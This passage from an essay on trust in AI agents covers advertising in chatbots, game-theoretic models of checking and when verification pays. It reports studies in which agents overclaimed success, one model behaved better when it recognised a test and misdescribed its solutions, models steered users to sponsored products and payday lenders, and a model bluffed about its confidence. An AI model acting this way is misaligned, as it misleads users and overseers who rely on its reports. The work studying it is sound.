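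At Astra's rate, someone who delegated ten such tasks a day would meet one of these cases about every five months. The monitor flagged lesser problems, such as overclaiming success, far more often, in 13.62 percent of Astra's tasks. But OpenAI's engineers are not typical customers, and the figures include only what the monitor recognised. OpenAI mostly blames overeagerness and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed, which again suggests a trained tendency.

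Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also gave false descriptions of some of its solutions.

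This resembles the hypothetical agent that served the traveller well only while every payment needed approval. It suggests strategy more strongly than anything in Vaid's experiments, although the added line might just have reminded the model of the rules. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

In 43 percent of its audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. OpenAI points out that a model may behave well because it suspects a test, or carelessly because it mistakes a real task for one.

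The shopping experiment has different limits. Its users sent one request and never replied, whereas a real traveller who saw a $336 fare could ask for something cheaper. The users were also either clearly rich or clearly poor, which may have made their wealth easier to detect than usual. The difference between Sol and Astra suggests that results for one model may be a poor guide to how its successor behaves.

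To estimate how often agents steer real customers badly, researchers would need records of purchases and of the options each agent passed over, and some idea of what the customers would have chosen themselves. Customers could tell researchers what they would have chosen, but the companies that run the agents own most of the records.

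## The company behind the system

These companies are trustees too. A traveller who depends on a booking agent also depends on its provider, which sets the agent's goals, can change the agent overnight and has test results the traveller has never seen. An agent could work exactly as its provider intended and still cost the traveller money.

### Trust in competence and trust in alignment

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of trust in AI assistants. Competence trust is trust that an assistant has the skills to do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is trust that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user, so that the product serves the user's interests. A traveller has competence trust if they expect the assistant to be able to find the cheapest flight, and alignment trust if they expect that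 the provider built it to look for that flight rather than the one with the best commission.

Users can misplace both competence trust and alignment trust. Marketing tends to exaggerate what assistants can do, and people see systems that act on their own as more competent. Alignment trust can come from an assistant's friendly manner or the role it plays. Someone who asks an assistant for medical advice, for example, may assume it is committed to their health as a doctor would be. Experience probably corrects misplaced competence trust faster than misplaced alignment trust, because users notice a hotel booked for the wrong night when they arrive, but they can't easily tell when a list of hotels is biased.

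Alignment trust can fail when the assistant does something its developer never wanted. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that gives unsafe advice because it learned from a forum where amateurs discuss their symptoms. Trust can also fail when the assistant does just what the developer wanted. They also imagine a user who thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit them, although the developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Users can't easily detect this because the developer knows far more about how the system works, what it optimises for and which safety checks it has passed.

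In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that providers of assistants owe their regular users something like the loyalty a trustee owes a beneficiary. The provider has continuing discretion over matters that affect the user's welfare, the user cannot verify how the provider uses it, and the user's reliance deepens over time. Doctors and teachers also have discretion, but they cannot change the terms of the relationship alone. A provider sets the terms by designing the system, and can revise both.

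Lange applies the argument to whoever has the relevant control, so a travel company that writes an agent's instructions and the developer that trained its model may each owe the traveller something. He leaves open what happens when users run a model on their own computers.

### Advertising in and around answers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free tier and its cheapest paid tier. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence answers, that they are labeled and appear separately from the answer, and that advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past responses to ads. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised not to accept money to influence answers, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing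 Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

Other providers have different advertising policies. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) documents that Google shows ads above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summaries in its search results, while Anthropic says Claude will stay free of ads.

OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT ads is growing quickly. It had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a rate of $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday. The $3 billion rate may have been a seasonal peak, and it is still small compared with the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2026.

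Nothing here shows that OpenAI has broken its promise, but most users cannot check whether it is kept, and a promise about answers leaves the company free to change its other rules. During the February test, ads could not appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. OpenAI had said from the start that it would expand the programme, and allowing health ads does not necessarily mean showing them beside conversations about health. Still, a user who agreed to the terms in February was under different ones by summer.

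Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether 23 models would steer users when a company asked them to, and found that most put the company's interests ahead of the user's in a variety of situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83 percent of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models.

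In the main test, the model worked as a booking assistant for a flight site, with instructions that mentioned a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one for $500 to $700 on a similar schedule. In other tests, the user had already chosen the unsponsored airline, or the user had money trouble and the model was instructed to promote payday lenders.

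| | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | 47% | 61% | 45% |
| Brought up a sponsored airline after the user had chosen another | 42% | 11% | 79% |
| Did not clearly disclose the sponsorship when doing so | 72% | 55% | 71% |
| Promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress | 96% | 100% | 100% |

These models were following a company's lead, unlike the agents that Priyanshu and colleagues tested, so their behaviour was not a failure of competence. A traveller's competence trust in such an agent could be well founded even if their alignment trust in the flight site was not. The experiments used invented sponsors, so they show what a company could get a model to do, not what any company does.

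Labelling ads may not solve the problem if the model's input includes them. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35 to 47.6 percent. A provider can avoid this by adding ads only after the model has written its answer.

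People may not notice unlabelled ads. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), Tang and Shin describe their experiment with a chatbot that worked undisclosed, personalised ads into its replies. Many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. Users may not be able to detect the ads from the quality of the answers either. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), the study behind the article, instructing a model to serve ads lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2 percent.

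Users can do something to protect themselves, though. When Maier and colleagues had the user first ask for a neutral comparison table, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 1.0 percent of trials, down from 46.9 percent, and the two OpenAI models never recommended it. This somewhat weakens Lange's claim that users cannot adequately protect themselves. But a user has to suspect a problem before asking for the table, and the table only helps with options the agent includes. Maier and colleagues do not think comparing prices would protect the user whom the model sends to a payday lender.

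Providers can also profit from what users tell them. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) typed a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what their websites sent elsewhere. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company, and fifteen shared the address or identifier of a conversation with advertising, analytics or social media services. Three sent readable text from prompts and responses to Microsoft Clarity, which lets website owners replay a visitor's session. The measurements show that users can tell little about where their conversations go, but they do not show that anyone misused the data. Companies often use such tools to find faults in a website.

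### Engagement, silent changes and lock-in

A provider that earns more when people come back has a reason to make its assistant agreeable. Gabriel and colleagues warn against assistants that say they missed the user, and against designs that please people at the expense of their longer-term interests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

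This looks more like a mistake than a plan to exploit anyone, and OpenAI reversed it quickly after people complained. But it shows how relying on a measure of satisfaction can make a system worse for its users. Lange argues that a provider has a conflict of interest whenever retention or satisfaction scores shape how it trains an assistant, even if no user is harmed. Lange seems right about the incentive, but people also return to products because they are useful, so high engagement is poor evidence of exploitation.

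Changes to a model are harder to notice when their effects are less obvious than flattery. Maier and colleagues calculated from Wu and colleagues' results that GPT-4o had originally recommended the sponsored flight about 71 percent of the time. In their own test, the rate was 45 percent. They think the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model behind the name, probably through further safety training. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they also found that small choices in how such a test is set up could shift a rate by tens of percentage points. If they are right, this change helped users, but a harmful change would have been just as hard for users to detect.

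Users can leave if an assistant changes for the worse, but leaving gets harder the longer they have used it. Lange points out that people who use an assistant for months invest in it by sharing information, building a history, adjusting it to their tastes and sometimes becoming attached to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people objected. Some of them preferred GPT-4o's manner to that of the more capable GPT-5.

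People who invest in an assistant are exposed to hold-up, in which the provider takes advantage of how much they would lose by leaving. When ads arrived in ChatGPT, free users who had spent a year building up a history there could accept the ads, pay for a higher tier, or turn the ads off in return for fewer messages a day. These terms are hardly extortionate, since someone has to pay for a free service, but a provider could impose worse ones.

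### Safe and unsafe providers

In all these cases, the provider can earn more by treating users worse. Whether it does depends partly on how users respond. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically, adapting an approach that *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) applied to two equal players. The model treats trust as a behaviour, checking less often, whereas McKnight and Chervany define it as a willingness. A user who stops checking out of laziness would therefore count as trusting in the model but not under McKnight and Chervany's definition.

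A user and a provider meet repeatedly, say for ten rounds, and the provider is either safe or unsafe in all of them. A safe provider pays extra each round to make its product safe, while an unsafe one saves that money but may face a penalty. "Unsafe" could also describe a booking agent that sells places in its rankings. For that agent, the cost of being safe is the commission it gives up.

Users follow one of five strategies. The table describes each strategy instead of using the paper's abbreviation, and its numbers are the ones Bashir and colleagues use in most of their simulations.

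| Strategy | Uses the system | Checks the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Always use | Every round | Never |
| Never use | Never | Never |
| Check every time | In the first round, then only if the provider was safe in the previous one | Every round |
| Trust after a good record | As above, until three safe rounds in a row, then every round | Every round at first, then a quarter of the time |
| Give up after a bad record | As for checking every time, until three unsafe rounds in a row, then never | Every round at first, then a quarter of the time |

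A trusting user who catches the provider being unsafe goes back to checking every time. So does a user who has given up but finds on an occasional check that the provider has become safe.

Suppose each round of use brings the provider a benefit of 4, safety costs it 1, and the penalty for being unsafe is 0.5. A safe provider earns 4 − 1 = 3 per round from anyone who uses its product. An unsafe provider earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 per round from users who never check. Users who check every time leave after the first round, so over ten rounds it earns an average of 3.5/10 = 0.35 per round from them.

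Suppose users gain 4 per round from a safe system, lose 0.8 from an unsafe one, and lose 0.4 each time they check. All figures below are averages per round.

| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe provider | User's payoff, unsafe provider | Safe provider's payoff | Unsafe provider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Never use | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
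| Check every time | 3.60 | −0.48 | 3.00 | 0.35 |
| Trust after a good record | 3.81 | −0.48 | 3.00 | 0.35 |
| Give up after a bad record | 3.60 | −0.27 | 3.00 | 0.35 |

The trusting user checks in three rounds and has a one-in-four chance of checking in each of the other seven, so their average payoff per round is 4 − 0.4 × (3 + 7 × 0.25)/10 = 3.81. A user who checks every time loses an average of 0.48 per round with an unsafe provider because they use the system only once but lose 0.4 on every check. A safe provider with no users loses 1 because it still pays for safety.

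Being unsafe therefore pays only if enough users never check. If everyone uses the system and a share q of them never check, an unsafe provider earns 3.5q + 0.35(1 − q) on average. This exceeds the safe provider's 3 once q is above about 0.84. With these numbers, a provider earns more by being safe for everyone if more than about 16 percent of users would notice unsafe behavior and leave.

### Why checking erodes

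Those vigilant users benefit everyone else but get less themselves. Once providers are safe, a user who never checks gets 4.00 per round, a trusting user gets 3.81 and one who checks every time gets 3.60. The checks seem unnecessary because they find nothing wrong. Bashir and colleagues assume that people tend to copy others who are doing better, which here means those who never check.

The share of users who never check therefore slowly rises, and once it passes 84 percent, unsafe providers earn more than safe ones. At 90 percent, an unsafe provider earns about 3.19 and a safe one earns 3. As more providers switch, users who never check begin losing 0.80 a round and would do better to stay away. If they all leave, providers have no reason to become safe again, because safety costs money and attracts no users.

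How far this goes depends on the cost of checking. Bashir and colleagues ran a simulation in which the penalty (0.1) was well below the cost of safety (0.5). When checking cost little, providers quickly became safe and stayed safe throughout the run. When it cost 0.5, providers swung between safe and unsafe as users relaxed and then became vigilant again. When it cost 1, users stopped checking early, providers took advantage, and eventually hardly anyone used the system.

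### Three long-run outcomes

Bashir and colleagues also found that three simple outcomes are stable, meaning that the population returns to them after a small disturbance.

| Long-run outcome | Stable when |
|---|---|
| Providers are unsafe and nobody uses their systems | Unsafe systems do users more harm than good |
| Providers are unsafe and everybody uses their systems | Unsafe systems still do users more good than harm, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
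| Providers are safe and everybody uses their systems | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

In the worked example, the good outcome is not stable because the penalty of 0.5 is below the cost of being safe, which is 1. With a penalty of 1.5, a provider whose users never checked would earn only 2.5 by being unsafe, less than it would earn by being safe.

The second outcome is probably the main worry with advertising. An agent that nudges travellers towards more expensive hotels may still save them hours of searching. If the bias cuts the value of using it from 4 to 2, people will keep using it, and the provider won't have to change to keep them. Much of the provider behaviour described above is similarly annoying or costly, but not bad enough to make people give up their assistants.

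Bashir and colleagues conclude that the good outcome requires penalties that exceed the extra cost of safety and checking that is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. The table omits the second condition because it affects which outcome the population reaches. If unsafe systems are harmful, the outcome in which nobody uses AI systems is stable even under a heavy penalty, so a market that starts there can stay there. Easy checking lets people try a system without much risk, so safe providers can win them over.

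In further simulations, users and providers learned from their own trial and error instead of copying others. Safe provision then survived higher checking costs, because learners sometimes choose at random, which keeps a few checkers in the population. When learners made 10 percent of their choices at random, 56 percent of providers stayed safe even at a checking cost of 2. When they made only 1 percent at random, safe provision collapsed at that cost.

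### What the model leaves out

The paper lists several simplifications. Any user is equally likely to meet any provider, everyone is equally good at checking, and the regulator appears only as a fixed penalty. The paper also leaves out differences in how much people can see of a provider's failures, which is a large omission given how much more providers know than users do.

In the payoff table, an unsafe provider pays the penalty in every round of use, even if none of its users ever check. Someone else must therefore be catching violations, and the 0.5 must be an average. A fine of 10 with a 5 percent chance of getting caught would have the same effect. Even a large fine can therefore average less than the cost of safety if regulators rarely detect violations.

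Users can also leave freely in the model, whereas real users get locked in. Suppose users discover in the first round that a provider is unsafe but cannot switch until after the ninth. The provider then receives a payoff of 3.5 in nine of the ten rounds, an average of 3.15, which is more than a safe provider receives, even though every user checked.

Perhaps the most important gap is that providers in the model never change their behaviour partway through, so none can gain a user's trust in order to exploit it. Suppose a provider behaved safely for three rounds, then turned unsafe once the user checked only a quarter of the time. On average it would get about 3.5 unsafe rounds before a check caught it and the user left for good, and it would earn about 2.1 per round, compared with 3 for staying safe. But if the user checked only 5 percent of the time, the same provider would earn just over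 3 per round, slightly more than by staying safe.

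## When checking an AI system is worth its cost

A user who checks a provider only a quarter of the time saves effort but is easier to exploit. Several scholars think saving this effort is the main benefit of trust. The sociologist Luhmann argued that people trust so that they don't have to work out every way an interaction could go. The philosopher Taddeo holds that more trust in an artificial agent means less effort spent supervising it, and Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that trust in the strict sense is opposed to monitoring. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) use this idea to measure trust by how far people or machines have stopped checking what a partner did.

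### Checking until a partner has a good record

Perret and colleagues study pairs of players who meet for about 50 rounds and can cooperate or defect in each. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Checking what the other player did lowers a player's payoff, by 0.25 in many of their simulations. Of the five strategies, one always cooperates and one always defects, whatever the partner does. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so it requires a check every round. The trusting strategy starts the same way, but once cooperative moves outnumber defections by three, the player checks only a quarter of the time. If a check then reveals a defection, the player returns to tit-for-tat for good. The exploiting strategy cooperates until the partner starts checking less often, then defects in every round after that.

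Exploiting a trusting player is a poor strategy in a long game. Suppose defecting against a cooperator yields 1.5. By the formula in the paper, an exploiter earns about 8 over 50 rounds, because a check soon exposes the defection, while a player who kept cooperating would earn 50. Even if the trusting player checked only 4 percent of the time, the exploiter would earn about 34. But the stakes in this game never change, and an exploiter who could wait for one very large prize might do much better.

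When checking was moderately expensive, the trusting strategy was the most successful of the five in games with a strong temptation to defect, and players cooperated more when it was available. In games where players mainly needed to coordinate, the strategy made little difference unless players sometimes made mistakes. Two tit-for-tat players can spend many rounds retaliating after a single accidental defection, but a trusting player who isn't checking overlooks it. This advantage held for error rates up to about 10 percent.

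The players could not adjust how long they waited before checking less or how often they checked after that, and trust never recovered once lost. In their earlier version of the model, Han and colleagues argued that checking takes more effort when the partner is an AI system, because its actions are less transparent, and that people will therefore use trusting strategies more often with machines. Users would then check AI systems less, even though more could be hidden from them.

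### Three ranges of reliability

Coleman's condition shows when checking is worthwhile for the traveller. A good trip is worth $40 and a bad one costs $360, so booking without a check pays if the probability of a good outcome, p, is above 0.90. Now suppose the traveller can compare each booking with the original request before the cancellation period ends. This takes $5 worth of time and prevents the loss in 80 percent of bad cases, so the average loss from a bad booking falls to $72. The expected results per trip are

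without a check: 40p − 360(1 − p) = 400p − 360

with a check: 40p − 72(1 − p) − 5 = 112p − 77

| p | Without a check | With a check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −$120.00 | −$9.80 | Refuse |
| 0.80 | −$40.00 | $12.60 | Delegate and check |
| 0.88 | −$8.00 | $21.56 | Delegate and check |
| 0.95 | $20.00 | $29.40 | Delegate and check |
| 0.99 | $36.00 | $33.88 | Delegate without checking |

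Delegating with a check beats refusing when p is above 77/112, or about 0.69. Delegating without a check becomes better still when 400p − 360 exceeds 112p − 77, or when p is above about 0.98. The traveller should therefore refuse below 0.69, delegate and check between 0.69 and 0.98, and delegate unchecked above 0.98. Being able to check is worth most when p is 0.90, where it raises the trip's expected value from zero to $23.80.

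Checking is also worthwhile only when the possible loss falls in a middle range. With p at 0.95, a $5 check isn't worth buying if a bad trip costs less than $125. If a bad trip costs more than $3,300, the traveller should refuse even with a check, because the check misses too much. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives a similar result for AI agents deciding whether to verify stored information. If the stakes are high enough, no answer from an imperfect verifier would make the agent willing to act, so verifying is a waste.

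The traveller also has to learn what p is. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies the standard statistical rule that a user needs about 3/q audits in a row without an error to be 95 percent confident that a system's error rate is below q. The traveller's threshold is about 1.7 percent, which requires 172 trips in a row without an error. At four trips a year, this would take 43 years, and the provider would have replaced the model many times by then. Travellers who pooled their records could collect enough in a day if they used the same model for similar trips.

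Better AI may not reduce the errors that get through. In Lijo's model, workers choose how long to check. As long as checking is worthwhile, a well-informed worker's finished work has the same error rate however accurate the AI is, because workers spend less time checking a more accurate system.

### What the number of checks shows about trust

The three ranges show a problem with using checks to measure trust. A traveller never checks an agent they think is nearly perfect, but they also never check one they think is hopeless, because they never use it. The measure therefore works only for people who have already delegated, and even then it depends on the cost of checking. If a better interface cut that cost from $5 to $1, the traveller should check any agent with p below about 0.997. Someone who put p at 0.99 would start checking, although their opinion of the agent and their willingness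 to depend on it had not changed.

McKnight and Chervany's definition also divides the middle range at 0.90. Below that point, the traveller delegates only because they can check and step in, so they are relying on control. Between 0.90 and 0.98, the traveller would be willing to delegate without the check, but uses it because it is worth more than $5. This traveller can trust the agent and still check every booking. Perret and colleagues would count the two travellers as equally distrustful.

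Willingness to depend is one reason for checking less, along with the cost of checking, low stakes, laziness and not knowing how to check. Perret and colleagues still have a good reason to measure checking, because it can be observed in people and machines without access to their thoughts. An experimenter who holds the cost and the stakes fixed and varies only the partner's record can learn quite a lot from it.

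Frequent checking may also reflect poor judgement about when checks are useful. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven language models 324 simulated collaborations in which the best choice at each of three stages could be calculated. In 32 of them, an optional test of a partner was not worth its fee, yet Claude Sonnet 5 bought the test in 29. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have improved the next decision, whatever the result. Sonnet wasn't simply cautious, because it also passed up chances to learn about partners through ordinary work in 14 of the 15 cases where this would have been worthwhile. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

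### When the trustee knows about the check

The three ranges are based on the assumption that p stays the same whether or not the traveller checks. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) drops this assumption in a model of an employer and a worker. The employer either trusts the worker or pays to monitor them, and a worker caught shirking loses their wage. Monitored workers are therefore more likely to do the job, even if the monitoring sometimes misses shirking. James reserves the word "trustworthy" for workers who do the job unmonitored, because an employer who monitors a worker is not trusting them.

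A trustee that behaves better when checked can also mislead the traveller. The hypothetical agent that did well only under supervision has a record of 99 percent, which is above the 0.98 threshold. The traveller should still keep checking it, because with checks the traveller earns about $34 a trip instead of losing $80. Perret and colleagues compare their exploiting strategy to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight.

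The traveller can avoid this problem by using checks that the agent cannot predict or detect, because its record on checked trips is then a fair sample of all its trips. But the checks that best prevent harm are often easy to detect. An agent that must wait for approval before paying can tell that someone is supervising it. Reading the log a week later is easier to hide but comes too late to stop a payment. A traveller might therefore use approvals to prevent losses, and occasional unannounced reviews to find out how the agent behaves when it doesn't need approval.

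Checks may deter less here than in James's model, because one traveller's private check puts very little of the provider's revenue at risk.

### AI agents that check each other

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by how often agents paid to check a teammate. Four agents played repeated games in which they had to assemble a four-part password to escape. Each agent knew the answer to its own puzzle and could spend a coin to see another puzzle and solve it. If an agent volunteered the right password, all the survivors escaped, but a wrong one killed the volunteer. If nobody volunteered, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three of the agents ran on the model being tested, and Chen scripted the fourth to be right or wrong on a fixed schedule.

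Some models check more than others regardless of their partner, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
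| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 percent when their partner was always right. GPT-5.4-mini cut back less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Chen argues that the agents were not just saving coins, because the size of the cut depended on the partner's record.

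Trust fell when a partner failed twice after being right for three games. Opus went from 1.33 checks a game to 2.51, and Sonnet from 2.20 to 2.87. A failure in the first game mostly kept trust from forming, though Sonnet later checked no more than it did with a flawless partner. The models also differed in which agents they checked after one early failure. GPT-5.1 aimed 48 percent of its checks at the agent that had failed, compared with 7 percent when it had no memory, while Opus and Sonnet spread their checks across the team much as before.

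Trust recovered more slowly than it had first developed, and its recovery depended on how the failures were spaced. When the partner failed in the first two games, 57 percent of Sonnet's later checks were on that partner. When the two failures came four games apart, the share was 24 percent, even though the last failure was more recent. An agent that only counted failures would not behave this way. Chen suggests that two failures in a row form a pattern of unreliability, which two separate failures do not.

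Models that checked less also tended to score higher. GPT-5.1 did best in every scenario and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst. Of Flash's deaths, 99 percent came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. These results are partly due to the rules, which punish delay severely and give each agent only four coins. A game with cheaper checks and no deadline would probably reward checking more.

The experiment was small, with five runs per model for the flawless partner, and all six models now have newer successors. The totals also include checks on every teammate, so the drop may show growing confidence in the whole team as well as in the scripted partner. Still, Chen's comparison with a memoryless version of the same model separates the effect of a partner's record from the model's usual caution, which removes one of the main weaknesses of counting checks.

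### When a system's own confidence can replace a check

A traveller could save the $5 if the agent reliably flagged the bookings it was unsure about. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines when users should act on such reports. In the paper's model, a system knows whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It earns a fee whenever the user delegates, so it has a reason to report high confidence even on hard tasks. The user doesn't know whether the system is honest or strategic, and sees how it performs only after delegating.

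The answer depends on what Arghal and colleagues call the trust index, the odds that a high report comes from an easy task rather than from a bluff. Suppose 70 percent of trips are easy for the agent, which gets 99 percent of them right, and it gets 60 percent of the hard ones right. Let s be the probability that the agent is strategic and bluffs on every hard trip. The trust index is then 0.7/(0.3s). To act on a high report, the traveller needs it to exceed

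(p needed − 0.60)/(0.99 − p needed)

If no check is available, the traveller needs p above 0.90, so the index must exceed 3.3. A high report is then enough if s is below 0.70. To replace the $5 check, the report must raise p above 0.98, which requires an index of about 52 and a probability of bluffing below about 4.5 percent. A report from a fairly dubious agent can therefore justify delegating to it, but a report can replace a cheap check only if the agent is almost certainly honest.

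Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-round game. If users took every report as honest, they would blame any failure after a high report on bad luck. A strategic system would then bluff, because it would lose nothing by doing so.

They also had a language model take the system's role and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. At that rate, a high report would raise the traveller's p to about 0.91, which is enough to delegate but well below the level needed to skip the check. On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, the incentive doubled its overconfidence. Answers it gave with at least 90 percent confidence were right 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 86.8 percent when the researchers asked for its confidence outside the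 game. The model was responding to a fee the researchers had described, so these rates may not apply to an assistant without such an incentive.

Agents can also check their own work before handing it over. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents tried to verify their solutions more than 99 percent of the time, and when they found an error they were usually right. But many wrong solutions passed their checks, and the agents repaired only about half of those they had correctly identified as wrong. Since agents almost always check their work, knowing that one has done so is little evidence that the work is correct.

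Claims about a system's track record can be just as misleading as claims about a single task. Lijo had a Claude model review short financial briefs containing nine figures, each of which it could look up. When told that the drafts were wrong 3 percent of the time, although the true rate was 30 percent, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when the model had the true rate. By the time estimates in its instructions, the model saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. Telling it to treat the track record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3 percent rate unverified and then checked nothing.

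### Checking on someone else's behalf

The traveller makes the effort to check and also bears any loss from not checking. In many workplaces, an employee decides whether to check an AI system, but the employer bears most of the loss from a mistake. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In their model, each extra task the worker delegates changes their payoff by the same amount, so they do best by delegating everything or nothing. As a result, a small difference in the ability to spot errors can lead two workers to work in completely different ways.

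Better AI can make the employer worse off in this model. With Huang and colleagues' default numbers, a worker succeeds 75 percent of the time, and a success is worth 14 more than a failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. Suppose a worker spots errors too rarely for checking to be worthwhile, and doing the task by hand takes effort worth 1 to them. Delegating to an AI system that succeeds 65 percent of the time would lower the worker's expected results by 1.4 (14 × 0.10), so they do the task by hand. If the system improves to 70 percent, the loss falls to 0.7, and the worker delegates everything. Although nobody in this example is lazy or mistaken about the AI system, the employer then loses 1.3 in expected results (26 × 0.05) and gets back only 0.3, its share of the effort saved.

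Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7 percent of cases, and the AI system alone did so in 36.8 percent. With the system's help, the clinician took about a third less time but matched the experts in only 39.5 percent of cases. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the system's errors. The example shows how to apply the model, but one clinician and 38 cases are too few to test it.

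*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person verify the result, so firms have a growing incentive to use AI output that nobody has checked. This is plausible for long and complex tasks, but the cost of checking might also fall quickly for code with good automatic tests or bookings with clear requirements.

### Matching the check to the task

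The value of a check depends on the task, so a single rule for everything an agent does would often be wasteful or unsafe. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, recommend adjusting oversight to a task's criticality (how much harm a failure would do), its reversibility and its verifiability (how easily someone can tell whether the result is right). These correspond roughly to quantities in the traveller's calculation. Criticality sets the possible loss, verifiability sets how much work a check takes and what share of faults it catches, and reversibility determines whether a fault found afterwards can still be put right.

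The table applies the same calculation to four tasks. Each is worth $40 if it goes well, and each check costs $5.

| Task | Possible loss | Faults the check prevents | Refuse if p is | Delegate and check if p is | Delegate unchecked if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an itinerary | $5 | 80% | below 0.11 | never | above 0.11 |
| Book a refundable hotel | $60 | 80% | below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |
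| Book the whole trip | $360 | 80% | below 0.69 | 0.69 to 0.98 | above 0.98 |
| Fill in an unfamiliar visa form | $360 | 10% | below 0.90 | never | above 0.90 |

Neither the itinerary nor the visa form is worth checking. A bad itinerary does too little harm to justify the effort. Tomašev and colleagues likewise describe a "complexity floor" below which short, predictable, low-stakes tasks can skip their more elaborate procedures. A mistake on the visa form could do a lot of harm, but the traveller doesn't know enough to find it.

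For tasks like the visa form, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "contract-first decomposition", splitting a task into smaller parts until someone can verify each one. The traveller can compare the passport number and travel dates with their own documents, leaving the choice of visa category as the hard part. This won't work for every task, because a plan can be bad as a whole even if each part looks fine. People also have to spend time dividing the work and checking the pieces.

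Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish checking an outcome from checking the process that led to it. Process checks take more resources, but they suit long or critical tasks, where waiting for the outcome might mean finding a fault too late.

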